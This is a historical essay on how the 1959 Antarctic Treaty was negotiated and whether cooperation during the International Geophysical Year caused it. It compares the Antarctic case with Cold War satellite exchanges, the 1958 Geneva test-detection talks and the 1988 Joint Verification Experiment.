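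By 3 November Argentina and Australia had a compromise. Countries could set off non-military explosions or dispose of nuclear waste, but only after notifying and consulting the others. Phleger's report of that day's debate shows how little support the compromise had, even from one of its sponsors:

| Delegation | Position on 3 November |
|---|---|
| Argentina | Preferred a complete ban, but would accept the compromise |
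| Soviet Union | Wanted a complete ban, but could accept a treaty without an article on the subject |
| Chile | Wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but would allow other uses of atomic energy with every party's approval |
| New Zealand | Preferred a complete ban, then explosions by unanimous consent, then the compromise |

The Soviet delegation argued that the exception would undermine Article I and make inspection harder. The second argument was a good one, because a device for digging a harbour may look much like a weapon, and inspectors who found one would have had to judge what its owners meant to do with it. Under a complete ban, they would only have to establish that a country was preparing an explosion.

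The United States gave way near the end of the conference. Musto thinks it did so partly because it wanted to win a propaganda victory, keep Soviet missiles out of Antarctica, and prevent communist China from gaining an unregulated foothold there. Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, also stresses the anti-nuclear movement's influence and sees American policy as less enlightened than other accounts often suggest. The IGY plays little part in either explanation. Argentina, one of the most difficult parties over scientific freedom, was largely responsible for the treaty's strictest prohibition.

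Article V bans all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica, though a later international agreement could replace these rules if every state with a vote joined it. Nuclear power remained legal, and the United States ran a reactor at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972. After shutting it down, the United States had to remove more than 12,000 tons of contaminated soil.

### Inspection

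Article VII gives inspectors "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of Antarctica, which exchanged scientists do not have. They can inspect all stations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft where they load or unload. Any state with a vote can send its own nationals as inspectors, and it only has to give the inspectors' names to the other voting states. It can also observe any area from the air.

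Governments must also give advance notice of their expeditions, their occupied stations, and any military personnel or equipment they plan to send. Inspectors can compare what they find with these notices. Hayton expected the paperwork to create work for many officials, though governments already exchanged much of this information informally.

The United States made the agreement conditional on verification, which means checking by agreed means that a party is keeping its promises. The State Department required an effective American right to inspect all activities in Antarctica. The treaty set up no international inspectorate, so neither Washington nor Moscow had to rely on a neutral body's judgement.

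In 1955, the Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's proposal for mutual aerial inspection. It probably found inspection easier to accept in Antarctica because it apparently had no military installations there to hide. Opening its Mirny station to foreigners revealed very little about Soviet forces elsewhere, and the United States gave the Soviets the same access to its stations.

### Courts, new members and the length of the treaty

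The Soviet Union largely got its way on how to settle disputes. The United States and Britain wanted the International Court of Justice to have compulsory jurisdiction, but the Soviet and Latin American delegations refused. Under Article XI, a dispute goes to the Court only if all the parties to it consent, so Britain's 1955 cases would have failed under the treaty too.

The United States got most of what it wanted on membership. It had instructed its delegates to reject any clause that let in states outside the United Nations and its specialised agencies. Under Article XIII, any UN member can join, but other states need the consent of every state with a vote. Taiwan then held China's seat at the UN, so the People's Republic could not join without that consent. It joined in 1983, after taking over the seat, and gained a vote in 1985 through its research.

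Argentina and Chile wanted a treaty that lasted only ten years. As a compromise, the delegates agreed that after thirty years any state with a vote could call a conference to review the treaty. The treaty does not expire at that point, whether or not anyone calls a conference. If a conference approves an amendment that has not taken effect within two years, any party can give notice to withdraw, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. Hayton pointed out that the original signatories had no way to leave for the first thirty years.

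On 1 December 1959, seventeen people signed the treaty on behalf of twelve states. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* wrongly gives the number of states as eighteen.

### The treaty since 1961

Governments did not begin inspections at once. In late 1961 the State Department circulated draft rules on what foreign inspectors could see at American stations, which let them look at a secret document only closely enough to confirm that it was a document. At the second consultative meeting, in 1962, the Soviet delegates were friendly but had so far avoided mentioning inspection, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty*. New Zealand carried out one of the first inspections in late 1963, at American stations. American inspectors visited Soviet and other foreign stations early in 1964 and reported no violations.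 Because New Zealand, an ally, had already inspected American stations, it was probably easier to treat the American visit to Soviet stations as routine.

The treaty also survived a war between two of its members. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain recaptured them that June. The islands lie north of 60°S, outside the treaty area, and neither country extended the fighting to the stations further south. Both countries stayed in the treaty, and as the war ended their delegates attended the same talks in Wellington on Antarctic minerals.

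Those talks dealt with a gap in the original text. In the 1970s Rush told President Nixon in *Memorandum NSCU/DM–39A* that the treaty did not mention mining but clearly permitted it as a peaceful use. Governments agreed on a convention to regulate mining in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the treaty's members signed an environmental protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except research. It took effect in 1998. From 2048 any state with a vote can ask for a conference to review the protocol, but neither the ban nor the treaty expires that year.

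Twenty-nine of the treaty's 58 parties had a vote by 2024. Under Article IX, a measure takes effect only after approval by every state entitled to take part in the meeting that considered it. This protects claimants from a majority that recognises no claims, but it also lets one government block a measure that all the others support. In 2022 China blocked a proposal to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, and the members had still not adopted it by the end of the 2025 meeting in Milan. They also had not agreed to give votes to Canada and Belarus, which had both applied.

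## Did the science cause the treaty?

Popular accounts often present the Antarctic Treaty as the natural outcome of the IGY. Bulkeley (2009), in *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty*, calls this story the treaty system's "creation myth", accepting that it contains an important truth. But Bulkeley thinks it flatters earth scientists and neglects the many others who had argued for internationalising Antarctica since 1910.

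Historians explain the treaty in three main ways. Some hold that cooperation during the IGY built the trust between governments that led to the treaty. Others think the IGY mattered because it established a lasting Soviet presence in Antarctica and gave diplomats a formula they could reuse. A more sceptical group believes that governments acted out of strategic interest and used science as respectable cover. Officials' private papers are better evidence than their speeches for choosing between these explanations, because officials would have praised the science in public whichever was true.

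| Explanation | What private papers should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| Cooperation built trust | Officials grow less suspicious of their rivals during the IGY and give this as a reason for a treaty |
| The IGY brought in the Soviets and supplied a formula | Officials worry about Soviet bases and the end of the IGY, and their drafts borrow its rules |
| Strategic interest decided, with science as cover | Officials discuss security, cost and influence among themselves, and choose scientific language for outsiders |

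### Trust

Belanger's *Deep Freeze* (2006), a history of the IGY in Antarctica, draws on interviews, diaries, memoirs and official records. Its publisher says the scientists' "collaborative success over eighteen months inspired the Antarctic Treaty". The subtitle of Belanger's later chapter, *The International Geophysical Year in Antarctica* (2010), calls the IGY a triumph of "apolitical" science, politics and peace. The quotation marks suggest that Belanger did not think the science was free of politics. *Common interests in the international space of Antarctica* (Berkman, 2010) describes the treaty as a bridge between the superpowers, built on scientific cooperation that the IGY had started.

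Some of the people involved held a similar view. At the US Senate's ratification hearings, Laurence Gould, who had led the American delegation at the 1955 Paris conference, compared the treaty to Magna Carta. Brian Roberts, the Foreign Office's Antarctic specialist, looked back on forty years of polar affairs and said that "harmony has replaced discord" (quoted in Yao 2021, *An international hierarchy of science*).

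Twelve governments had kept to an informal agreement for eighteen months, which may plausibly have made them readier to sign a formal one. The best documentary evidence for this is that American planners decided in 1957 to postpone a territorial claim, partly to protect the cooperation in Antarctica. But a government can value an arrangement with a rival without trusting the rival, and the same planners still wanted to exclude the Soviet Union from any later settlement.

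The dates are a problem for the idea that the science caused the treaty. In the dissertation *Frozen Empires*, Howkins (2008) found that British, American, Australian and New Zealand officials began secret talks on Antarctica's political future in August 1957, when the IGY was only weeks old. American records mention talks in October. On either date, the officials had little experience of the IGY.

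By 23 January 1958, the British and New Zealand prime ministers, Harold Macmillan and Walter Nash, had agreed that an international scheme was the only feasible solution. A British telegram listed their reasons, which did not include good relations between scientists. The reasons were that rival claims could not produce a general settlement, Argentina and Chile would not go to arbitration, and Britain was wasting money defending its position against them.

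American suspicion of the Soviets also outlasted the IGY. In December 1958, its final month, the CIA told the Operations Coordinating Board that the Soviet Union intended to replace the United States as the leading power in Antarctica. The agency expected new bases, a nuclear-powered icebreaker and perhaps satellite launches from the Pole. A few weeks later, Harry Wexler, the meteorologist who had chosen Gordon Cartwright to winter at Mirny, told officials that the Soviets were good at sharing weather data but had not shared their oceanographic data, which took longer to prepare. In late November 1959, days before the signing, American officials feared that the Soviet delegation was trying to wreck the conference.

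The Soviet record also doesn't fit the idea that the scientists' trust spread to the diplomats. If it had, the talks should have gone best while the exchange of scientists was running. But from June to November 1958, while Soviet and American scientists were wintering at each other's bases, Soviet diplomats in Washington refused to discuss anything except procedure. The Soviet government came to agree on claims the next spring, after the exchange had lapsed.

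Six months into the IGY, Australia's cabinet came out strongly against the plans under discussion in Washington, and Macmillan and Nash discussed how to make the Australians "more amenable". Yet Australia should have had the most reason to change its mind, because more Soviet stations stood on land it claimed than on land claimed by any other country. Antonello (2013), in *Australia, the International Geophysical Year and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty*, argues that the IGY did not greatly change Australia's relationship with Antarctica, and that Australia's experience qualifies the usual account of the IGY as a transformative event.

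### Soviet bases and a ready formula

The papers fit much better with the explanation that the IGY put the Soviets in Antarctica and the other governments then had to deal with them. *On thick ice* (2008), a study of Antarctic science and politics up to 1980, describes the treaty as a response to the threat that Western governments saw in the Soviet bases. The bases alarmed Casey, and Dulles accepted Soviet participation because he saw no way to remove them without force.

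According to Howkins, officials at the four-power talks wanted to decide how to respond to the Soviet presence and to find a territorial arrangement that would end the dispute on the Peninsula. At first the Americans proposed a condominium of the seven claimants and the United States, together with a new American claim. The British thought that excluding the Soviet Union was untenable and that an American claim might provoke a Soviet one. By January 1958 the State Department had moved most of the way towards the British position, two months before the National Security Council did.

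Britain therefore had more influence on the American proposal than the public knew. Roberts recorded that his colleagues did not regret letting the United States present British ideas as its own. The United States was better placed to call a conference because it claimed no territory in Antarctica, and Argentina and Chile might have taken a British invitation as a sign of weakness.

The IGY also supplied part of the treaty's formula, including the list of countries to invite. But the main idea, freezing the claims, went back to the Chilean plan of 1948. When Macmillan told Nash in January 1958 that Britain wanted to "freeze" claims, he could have been thinking of that plan, the gentlemen's agreement, or both.

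This explanation works less well for the Soviet government, which had little reason to fear its own bases. Roberts was unsure why it had changed its position, but he guessed in 1959 that Soviet officials may have feared having a lower status than the claimants or being controlled by eleven other countries. Once they saw that the treaty would create no strong international authority, they may have preferred to present themselves as reducing tension. Roberts had no access to Soviet deliberations, but his guess fits the Soviet government's demand for equal treatment, which it had been making since 1950. IGY membership offered a simple way to meet that demand because it put claimants and non-claimants on the same list.

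### Strategic interest, empire and status

John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought that a "fear of chaos" over the claims, not altruism, had driven the negotiators to a treaty. He believed they gained little from it but all stood to lose something without it. Beck, who quotes Heap, adds that Antarctica's strategic value lay mostly in keeping rivals' weapons out, since governments had little wish to put their own there.

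Private papers contain many examples of officials using science for political ends. In January 1958 the four powers discussed a rule that only countries with a "direct and substantial interest" in Antarctica should help prepare the agreement. In practice this meant countries doing research there. Lord Hood, the British representative, said the rule would keep out "the Soviet puppets and other undesirables". Britain's delegation at the United Nations warned that a deal would probably require more concessions in an Assembly of 82 members. Scientific work was a convenient test because officials could defend it in public without explaining whom they wanted to exclude.

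A week before the conference opened, the US Operations Coordinating Board also discussed how to get the most propaganda from it. Daniels said he would rather get a good treaty first, and another official agreed.

Howkins connects the treaty to the decline of the British Empire. Macmillan's government was reviewing what each colony cost and what Britain got for it. The Antarctic survey that supported Britain's claim cost taxpayers £200,000 a year on top of the money from whaling taxes. The government noted that Britain would lose prestige and possibly strategic minerals if it left, and that the minerals would be easier to judge after the IGY. Howkins argues that British officials then deliberately used the goodwill around the IGY to exchange a contested formal claim for secure informal influence. He calls the result a kind of "frozen empire".

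Dodds adds that the Macmillan government discussed leaving Antarctica in 1958 and again in the early 1960s. In his view, the treaty saved British Antarctic science, because officials who dismissed the territorial claim could still see the value of the research. For Britain, at least, some of the causation therefore ran from the treaty to the science.

Yao argues more broadly that polar research gave states status by marking them as advanced and making their political ambitions in Antarctica look legitimate. Because governments already accepted this ranking of states by their research, they could use it as the basis for a bargain that froze the territorial claims. The bargain then gave the ranking legal force. If Yao is right, we would expect officials to have used research to sort states into insiders and outsiders, and states with weaker science to have objected.

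British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suggested to New Zealand's prime minister, Walter Nash, that India might join the new Antarctic authority. Officials in London quickly cabled that they had never seriously considered this. General Ramón Cañas, who had headed Chile's planning for the IGY, told a meeting about the Washington negotiations that Chile was losing rights with every accord. "In Antarctica the weapon is science," he said. Chile was the poorest of the twelve countries that did Antarctic research during the IGY, which together spent about $280 million on it.

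Yao's argument explains who got into the group better than what happened inside it. Once a country was in, the quality or quantity of its science made no difference to its formal power. Chile got the same vote as the United States, and South Africa got a seat without running a station on the continent.

Science also affected who took part, and was not just a pretext for choices that governments had already made. In January 1958, Australian and New Zealand officials reacted with "horror" to an American suggestion that Japan should take part, because Japan had renounced its rights in Antarctica after the war. Japan qualified under the same rule that kept India out, because it had an IGY station in Antarctica, so it was included against the wishes of two of the governments that had helped to plan the conference.

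Strategic interest and public pressure both shaped the nuclear ban. Moore, who stresses the anti-nuclear movement's influence on the treaty, argues that the United States resisted a test ban because it hoped to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests. At the conference, American delegates instead objected that a ban on all nuclear explosions might "dangerously limit scientific enquiry". If Moore is right, the delegates were using science as cover for a strategic interest.

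The movement also affected research indirectly. On 10 November 1959 Argentina's parliament called for a complete ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Six days later the Argentine delegate said that his government would accept the article on scientific freedom, on condition that the treaty also dealt with nuclear explosions. American officials had already reasoned that protection from fallout might make that article easier for Argentina and Chile to accept. The delegates therefore secured the treaty's main promise to scientists partly by agreeing to address nuclear explosions.

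Strategic interest alone does not explain why the treaty came when it did, because the United States had been trying to settle the dispute for strategic reasons since 1948. In *A ‘sort’ of self-denial* (2009), Moore writes that Washington succeeded in promoting science and cooperation but gave up formalising American rights, an objective that many officials thought more important. The arrival of the Soviet bases is the most plausible reason the United States became willing to make that choice.

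### Antarctica without the IGY

Governments already had a workable plan before the IGY, in Chile's proposal to suspend the territorial claims. According to an article in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, Chile and the United States had agreed on a revised version by 1950 because both wanted to exclude the Soviet Union. That version was never adopted, so a shortage of good ideas does not explain why there was no treaty before 1957.

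The Chilean plan had no deadline, did not include the Soviet Union, and gave the claimants little reason to hurry. By 1958 the gentlemen's agreement was about to lapse, the Soviets were in the negotiations, and other countries had bases on land the claimants considered theirs.

But the comparison between 1950 and 1958 cannot isolate the effect of the IGY, because much else changed in those years. Stalin died, and a coup removed Argentina's president, Juan Perón, who had made Antarctica a national cause. The Suez crisis of 1956 pushed Britain to reconsider the cost of its empire, and Antarctic whaling was heading for collapse. Any of these changes might have made a settlement easier even without the IGY.

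The Soviet Union might also have gone to Antarctica without the IGY. An oceanographic research ship had accompanied its whaling fleet since 1948, its scientists had long experience in the Arctic, and it had demanded a say in Antarctica's future in a 1950 note. But a Soviet expedition would most likely have arrived later and without an invitation, and there would have been no understanding that its bases had no bearing on sovereignty. In 1957 American planners were ready to put forward a US claim if the Soviets made one. Without the IGY they would have had one less reason for restraint, and a race to claim territory would have been a real possibility.

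If the Soviets had stayed away, the United States would have felt less pressure to act. Britain might have withdrawn to save money, which would have left Argentina and Chile to divide the Peninsula. The Western governments might eventually have agreed to suspend their claims among themselves, as Chile had proposed. Such a deal would not have bound the Soviet Union, which could still have built a station wherever it liked.

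The IGY was therefore probably necessary for a treaty with these twelve members in 1959, though some other settlement might have come later. But it was far from sufficient. Dodds found that before and during the conference, officials in Britain, Australia and New Zealand planned for several outcomes, including no treaty. France, Argentina and the Soviet Union each delayed the negotiations at some point. Hall (2023), in *International regime formation and leadership*, argues that such bargaining also needs political leadership, though leadership does not guarantee success. One example is Casey's private approach to a Soviet minister in March 1959, which owed little to science.

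The governments were also lucky with the timing. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, credited "favourable conditions" for the conference's success. Beck thinks the most important of these were the IGY and better East–West relations, including progress in the Geneva talks on nuclear testing and Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed. The thaw may have helped the delegates finish the treaty, but it does not explain why the United States had proposed one in May 1958.

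### Trust, information, forum and legal model

The IGY could have contributed to the treaty by building trust, giving governments information, bringing them into one forum, or providing a legal model. These effects are easy to confuse because they all involve the same scientists and stations, but the evidence for them varies considerably.

The evidence that the IGY served as a legal model for the treaty is strong. Articles II and III follow the IGY's wording and practice, and the gentlemen's agreement let diplomats see how a freeze worked with the Soviet Union taking part. Dodds warns against overstating this, because the claimants accepted the arrangement knowing it would last only eighteen months. Their compliance with a temporary rule did not prove that they would accept a permanent one, and the French and Argentine objections of 1959 showed how hard that step was.

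The IGY's role as a forum is also well documented, but it mainly supplied the list of countries that negotiated. Diplomats held most of their preparatory meetings in the board room of the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, but they did not negotiate through CSAGI or SCAR, the scientists' own committees. The IGY gave them a group small enough to negotiate in private, in which claimants and non-claimants were already used to meeting.

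The effect of information is harder to measure. Howkins makes the strongest case that it mattered. IGY research on ice and weather suggested that mining would be impractical, and geologists working alongside the programme found no deposits worth exploiting. In his account, these results helped convince British officials that exclusive sovereignty was not worth maintaining. The United States learned that much of the unclaimed sector was probably under water, which made it less attractive to claim.

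The timing weakens this argument somewhat. British officials had drawn up a detailed plan for an international regime by January 1958, long before scientists had analysed most of the IGY data. Howkins replies that useful impressions began to arrive during the preparatory season of 1956–57, and that the results confirmed what many officials already suspected. A safer claim is that the findings made an existing British policy easier to defend. They had little effect on Argentina and Chile, which regarded the Peninsula as national territory whatever it contained. Chile's foreign minister had said in 1947 that his country would have to defend its sector even if it held nothing but cold and desolation.

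Governments also learned about each other. The CIA noted in January 1958 that, apart from weather data, the Soviet Union had not shared its results in the earth sciences before the IGY. During the IGY, American scientists could see some of what Soviet scientists could do. This did not reassure Washington, because the Soviets turned out to be ahead in several fields. Better information about a rival can worry a government and so make it more willing to negotiate.

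The papers give the least support to the idea that trust led to the treaty. Scientists from rival countries worked well together and many became friends, but the officials who decided on a treaty seldom gave this as a reason, and those in Washington remained suspicious to the end. The governments had, however, behaved as though one limited rule, the gentlemen's agreement, bound them, so each had grounds to expect the others to keep a similar promise about claims. They had no such experience with weapons, and the United States insisted on the right to inspect for them.

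## Has shared science led rivals to agreements elsewhere?

During the IGY, countries launched the first satellites and set up stations across Antarctica. Issues in Science and Technology's *International Geophysical Year* (2026) credits it with starting the space age and leading "directly" to the Antarctic Treaty. But the United States and the Soviet Union began a space race, and they did not sign a treaty on space until 1967.

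The United States and the Soviet Union also used science to work towards limits on nuclear tests. In 1958 experts from both sides agreed on how to detect tests, but the ban that governments signed in 1963 did not cover underground explosions. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites, and a treaty signed in 1974 took effect in 1990.

These three selected cases can help show what aided or hindered agreement, but they cannot show how often shared science leads to it. All three involve the same two countries, and they are well known partly because they produced results.

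### Satellites

At Berkner's suggestion, American delegates proposed launching satellites for the IGY at the 1954 Rome meeting, while the Soviet delegates were visiting volcanoes. The White House announced an American satellite project on 29 July 1955. A few days later Leonid Sedov, who headed a Soviet commission on spaceflight, told reporters that the Soviet Union was considering one too.

The two sides then discussed their plans at IGY meetings for two years, but the Soviets revealed little. According to Bulkeley, the head of the Soviet IGY committee told the Barcelona meeting of September 1956 only that a satellite project existed. More than forty years later, James Van Allen, the physicist who had hosted the 1950 dinner, told Walsh that he remembered the Soviets describing their plans at Barcelona in "great detail" (Walsh (2001), in *Communicating Science in the Sputnik Era*). Bulkeley's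 version fits better with what happened in June 1957, when Belousov brought a written outline to Brussels. The chairman of the American satellite panel listed twelve points that the Americans had disclosed and the Soviets had not, including launch sites and tracking systems.

Secrecy was only part of the reason. Missile engineers led by Sergei Korolyov ran the Soviet satellite project, and the Soviet IGY committee had little to do with it, so the committee's delegates may often have had nothing more to tell.

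NOAA's *Rockets, Radar, and Computers* recounts that IGY planners had resolved that "all observational data" should be available to scientists in every country. Delegates at a conference in Washington tried to apply this policy to rockets and satellites in the first days of October 1957. They agreed on a two-page form that each country would fill in and circulate within two weeks of launching a rocket. The Soviet delegate accepted the form for weather rockets, but said his country would describe only the experiments and their containers for other research rockets. The delegates let each launching group decide whether to release its raw data.

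The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October, during the conference. Many delegates were at a reception in the Soviet embassy that evening when a New York Times reporter learned of the launch by phone and told Berkner, who announced it to the room.

The American tracking network was set up to receive 108 megahertz, but Sputnik transmitted at 20 and 40. The Soviets had sent these frequencies to Washington in a letter six weeks earlier, but nobody had passed it on to the satellite panel. A Soviet radio magazine had also described the signals that summer so that amateurs could listen for them. The Americans quickly modified some stations and were soon calculating the satellite's orbit.

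The rivals therefore shared mostly what the other side could observe for itself. They were more guarded about their rockets and the codes needed to turn a satellite's signals into measurements. Aronova writes that geophysical data had become an "exchange currency" between the two powers. In May 1960, for example, Van Allen telegraphed Sedov to ask for the code of the latest Sputnik and offered his own tape of its signals in return. Intelligence officers were also interested. After Van Allen returned from a conference in Moscow in 1959, a man he took to be from the CIA left him ten questions about Soviet research, including whether the Soviets had seemed evasive.

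The United States responded to Sputnik by speeding up its own launches. According to NASA's *The National Academy of Sciences and the Scientific Harvest, 1957-1959*, the American satellite panel sent other countries the orbital data it had obtained from Sputnik. But it put off proposing a data exchange with the Soviets because it expected them to keep their findings until they had analysed them fully. To get Explorer 1 into orbit by 31 January 1958, engineers left out the tape recorder for Van Allen's instrument, so about 85 per cent of its signals were lost when no ground station was in range. The race also paid for later Explorers, which carried better equipment and helped Van Allen's team map the radiation belts around the earth, the most important discovery of the IGY.

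The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, more than nine years after Sputnik. It bars countries from claiming territory in space or putting nuclear weapons into orbit. It does not limit ballistic missiles, which both the American and Soviet space programmes had grown out of.

The same scientific programme had such different results in Antarctica and in space mainly because governments had different things to lose. Neither superpower had combat forces in Antarctica, but a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to another continent. Governments were also under pressure to act on Antarctica because the gentlemen's agreement would soon end. Nobody claimed any part of space, and in 1958 governments faced no deadline to decide anything about it.

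### The Geneva Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had led the public to demand a ban on nuclear tests. The United States would not accept a ban unless it could detect cheating. Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet to study the problem. Khrushchev first refused, arguing that a ban was a political question, and then agreed.

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, during the IGY. Yevgeny Fyodorov, who led the Soviet delegation, was a founding member of his country's IGY committee. But this meeting differed from the IGY's because governments had chosen the delegates and given them a question to answer. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviets saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans saw them as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

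The Western delegates shared measurements from more than 200 observations of nuclear tests. The Soviets relied more on theory, and one of their Nobel laureates amused the Western scientists by saying the measurements must be wrong because they contradicted his theories. Both sides agreed they could detect explosions in the air and the oceans fairly easily, from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris.

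Underground explosions were much harder to identify, because they shake the ground as a small earthquake does. The experts planned to tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, it first moves down at some of them. The experts wanted a clear reading from at least five stations, and this requirement determined how many stations they needed in total.

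The Americans calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify most explosions of one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise, and the conference recommended 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships. This network was supposed to identify at least 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious events that it could not identify.

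The Soviet government would have had to allow 15 to 20 posts on its territory, each with a staff of at least thirty. It also accepted the principle of inspection, and foreign observers on Soviet aircraft that collected debris. In an account for the CIA, Herbert Scoville considered these major political concessions (Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*). Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a ban they could evade. Scoville reports that every Western delegate he discussed this with had changed his mind by the end. This is better evidence that joint technical work reduced suspicion than anything in the American papers on Antarctica.

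The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a suspension of tests and a control system based on the experts' report. Talks began on 31 October. By then the United States had carried out another test series, Hardtack II, and its seismologists were revising the estimates. In January 1959, American negotiators told the Soviets that the network would be much less effective than the experts had said.

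| Estimate | Experts, August 1958 | American officials, early 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size at which the network could identify 90 per cent of events | 5 kilotons | About 20 kilotons | Far smaller explosions, even with fewer stations |
| Earthquakes a year that could pass for a test of 5 kilotons or more | 20 to 100 worldwide | 700 to 3,000 worldwide, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China | About zero in the Soviet Union and China |

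The new estimates were also badly wrong. The experts had worked from a single underground test, and only two of the eight in Hardtack II produced enough seismic data to be useful, all of them in Nevada. To convert an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, into a seismic magnitude *m*, the Americans were apparently using the formula *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y*, which gives a magnitude of 4.75 for about 19 kilotons. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviets later tested, the formula turned out to be *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, which gives the same magnitude for only 2.5 kilotons. A Soviet test there would therefore have been much easier to detect than the Americans thought.

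A hint of this came in March 1960, when the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kyrgyzstan and reported seismic waves as strong as those from five kilotons in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter rejected the report because it lacked details. Richards and Zavales would now expect the two explosions to have about the same magnitude. More open data might have corrected the American estimate years earlier.

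Latter had also raised the problem of deliberate cheating. He calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A panel led by Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely. The Soviets were outraged that a country supposedly seeking a ban was studying ways to evade one, though they later conceded that the theory was sound.

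The diplomats spent the next few years arguing over inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which offered three. The talks ended in January 1962 without a treaty. In March, Washington told its negotiators that underground tests still required international monitoring, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*.

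On 5 August 1963, almost five years after the experts finished, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) counts it as the Cold War rivals' first major formal arms control agreement. The treaty required no foreign stations or inspectors, because countries could monitor these tests from outside one another's territory. Testing continued underground, at about one explosion a week worldwide for the next thirty years.

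Poor data were only part of the reason governments did not agree to a complete ban. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could meet the American standard of 1963 without the network, but governments still did not ban underground tests. Scientists could estimate how many tests a network would miss, but governments had to decide how many missed tests they could tolerate, and they had asked the experts to help answer that question too. Countries agreed on a complete ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*).

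The negotiations greatly benefited seismology. Before 1960 the American government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year for research and better instruments, and the government provided it. The money helped pay for a network of about 125 standard stations, whose records contributed to the theory of plate tectonics.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

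Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it for sixteen years, although both governments said they were keeping to the limit.

The dispute was about measurement. Any seismic station could detect a test this large, but the Americans were unsure how to calculate its yield. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, and the rock under the Soviet sites does not. This difference had made Soviet tests seem too hard to detect in 1959, and it now meant that the Americans overestimated the tests' yields if they applied their Nevada formula without a correction. They had seen the size of the error in 1965, when an 80-kiloton test in Alaska looked like 300 kilotons. An air force panel accepted in 1977 that Soviet readings needed correcting,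 but it recommended only about half the correction the data supported. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, blame this choice for the repeated American accusations in the 1980s that the Soviets had probably broken the treaty.

The remaining uncertainty was large but manageable. American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining *Z* independent methods, each uncertain by a factor *K*, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of *K* to the power 1/√*Z*, so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. Explosions of known size at the Soviet site would have improved the estimates further.

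The Reagan administration preferred to estimate yields with a method called CORRTEX, which required engineers to work near a rival's bomb before it went off. They drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and engineers estimate the yield from the shock's speed, which they measure by how fast the cable shortens.

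In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They proposed that each side try out its methods on the other's explosions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*). The two governments agreed at the Washington summit that December to design the experiment, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). They carried out one test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each team brought its own equipment to both sites. The two sides also exchanged the yields of past tests, as the 1974 treaty had called for.

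The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, using the method the Americans had called unreliable. American officials said the test was within the limit, and they were probably right, because CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30 per cent. The results suggested that both methods were usable and that a reading slightly over the limit did not prove cheating.

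After the Semipalatinsk test, the White House said that the experiments should allow the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators completed new rules that combined on-site measurement with seismic monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it took effect on 11 December, about 28 months after the Nevada test. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, presents the experiment as the step that made agreement on the rules possible.

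van der Vink and Paine accept that it set a useful precedent but doubt that measurement was the real obstacle. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the debate over the threshold to put off a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only when a country announces a test in advance, so it cannot catch a secret one. Both men worked for organisations with a stake in the argument: van der Vink's was a seismology consortium, and Paine's, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had run its own monitoring stations with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But a former Pentagon official had made much the same point in 1988. He wrote that some people in the government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues because they would slow progress towards a complete ban.

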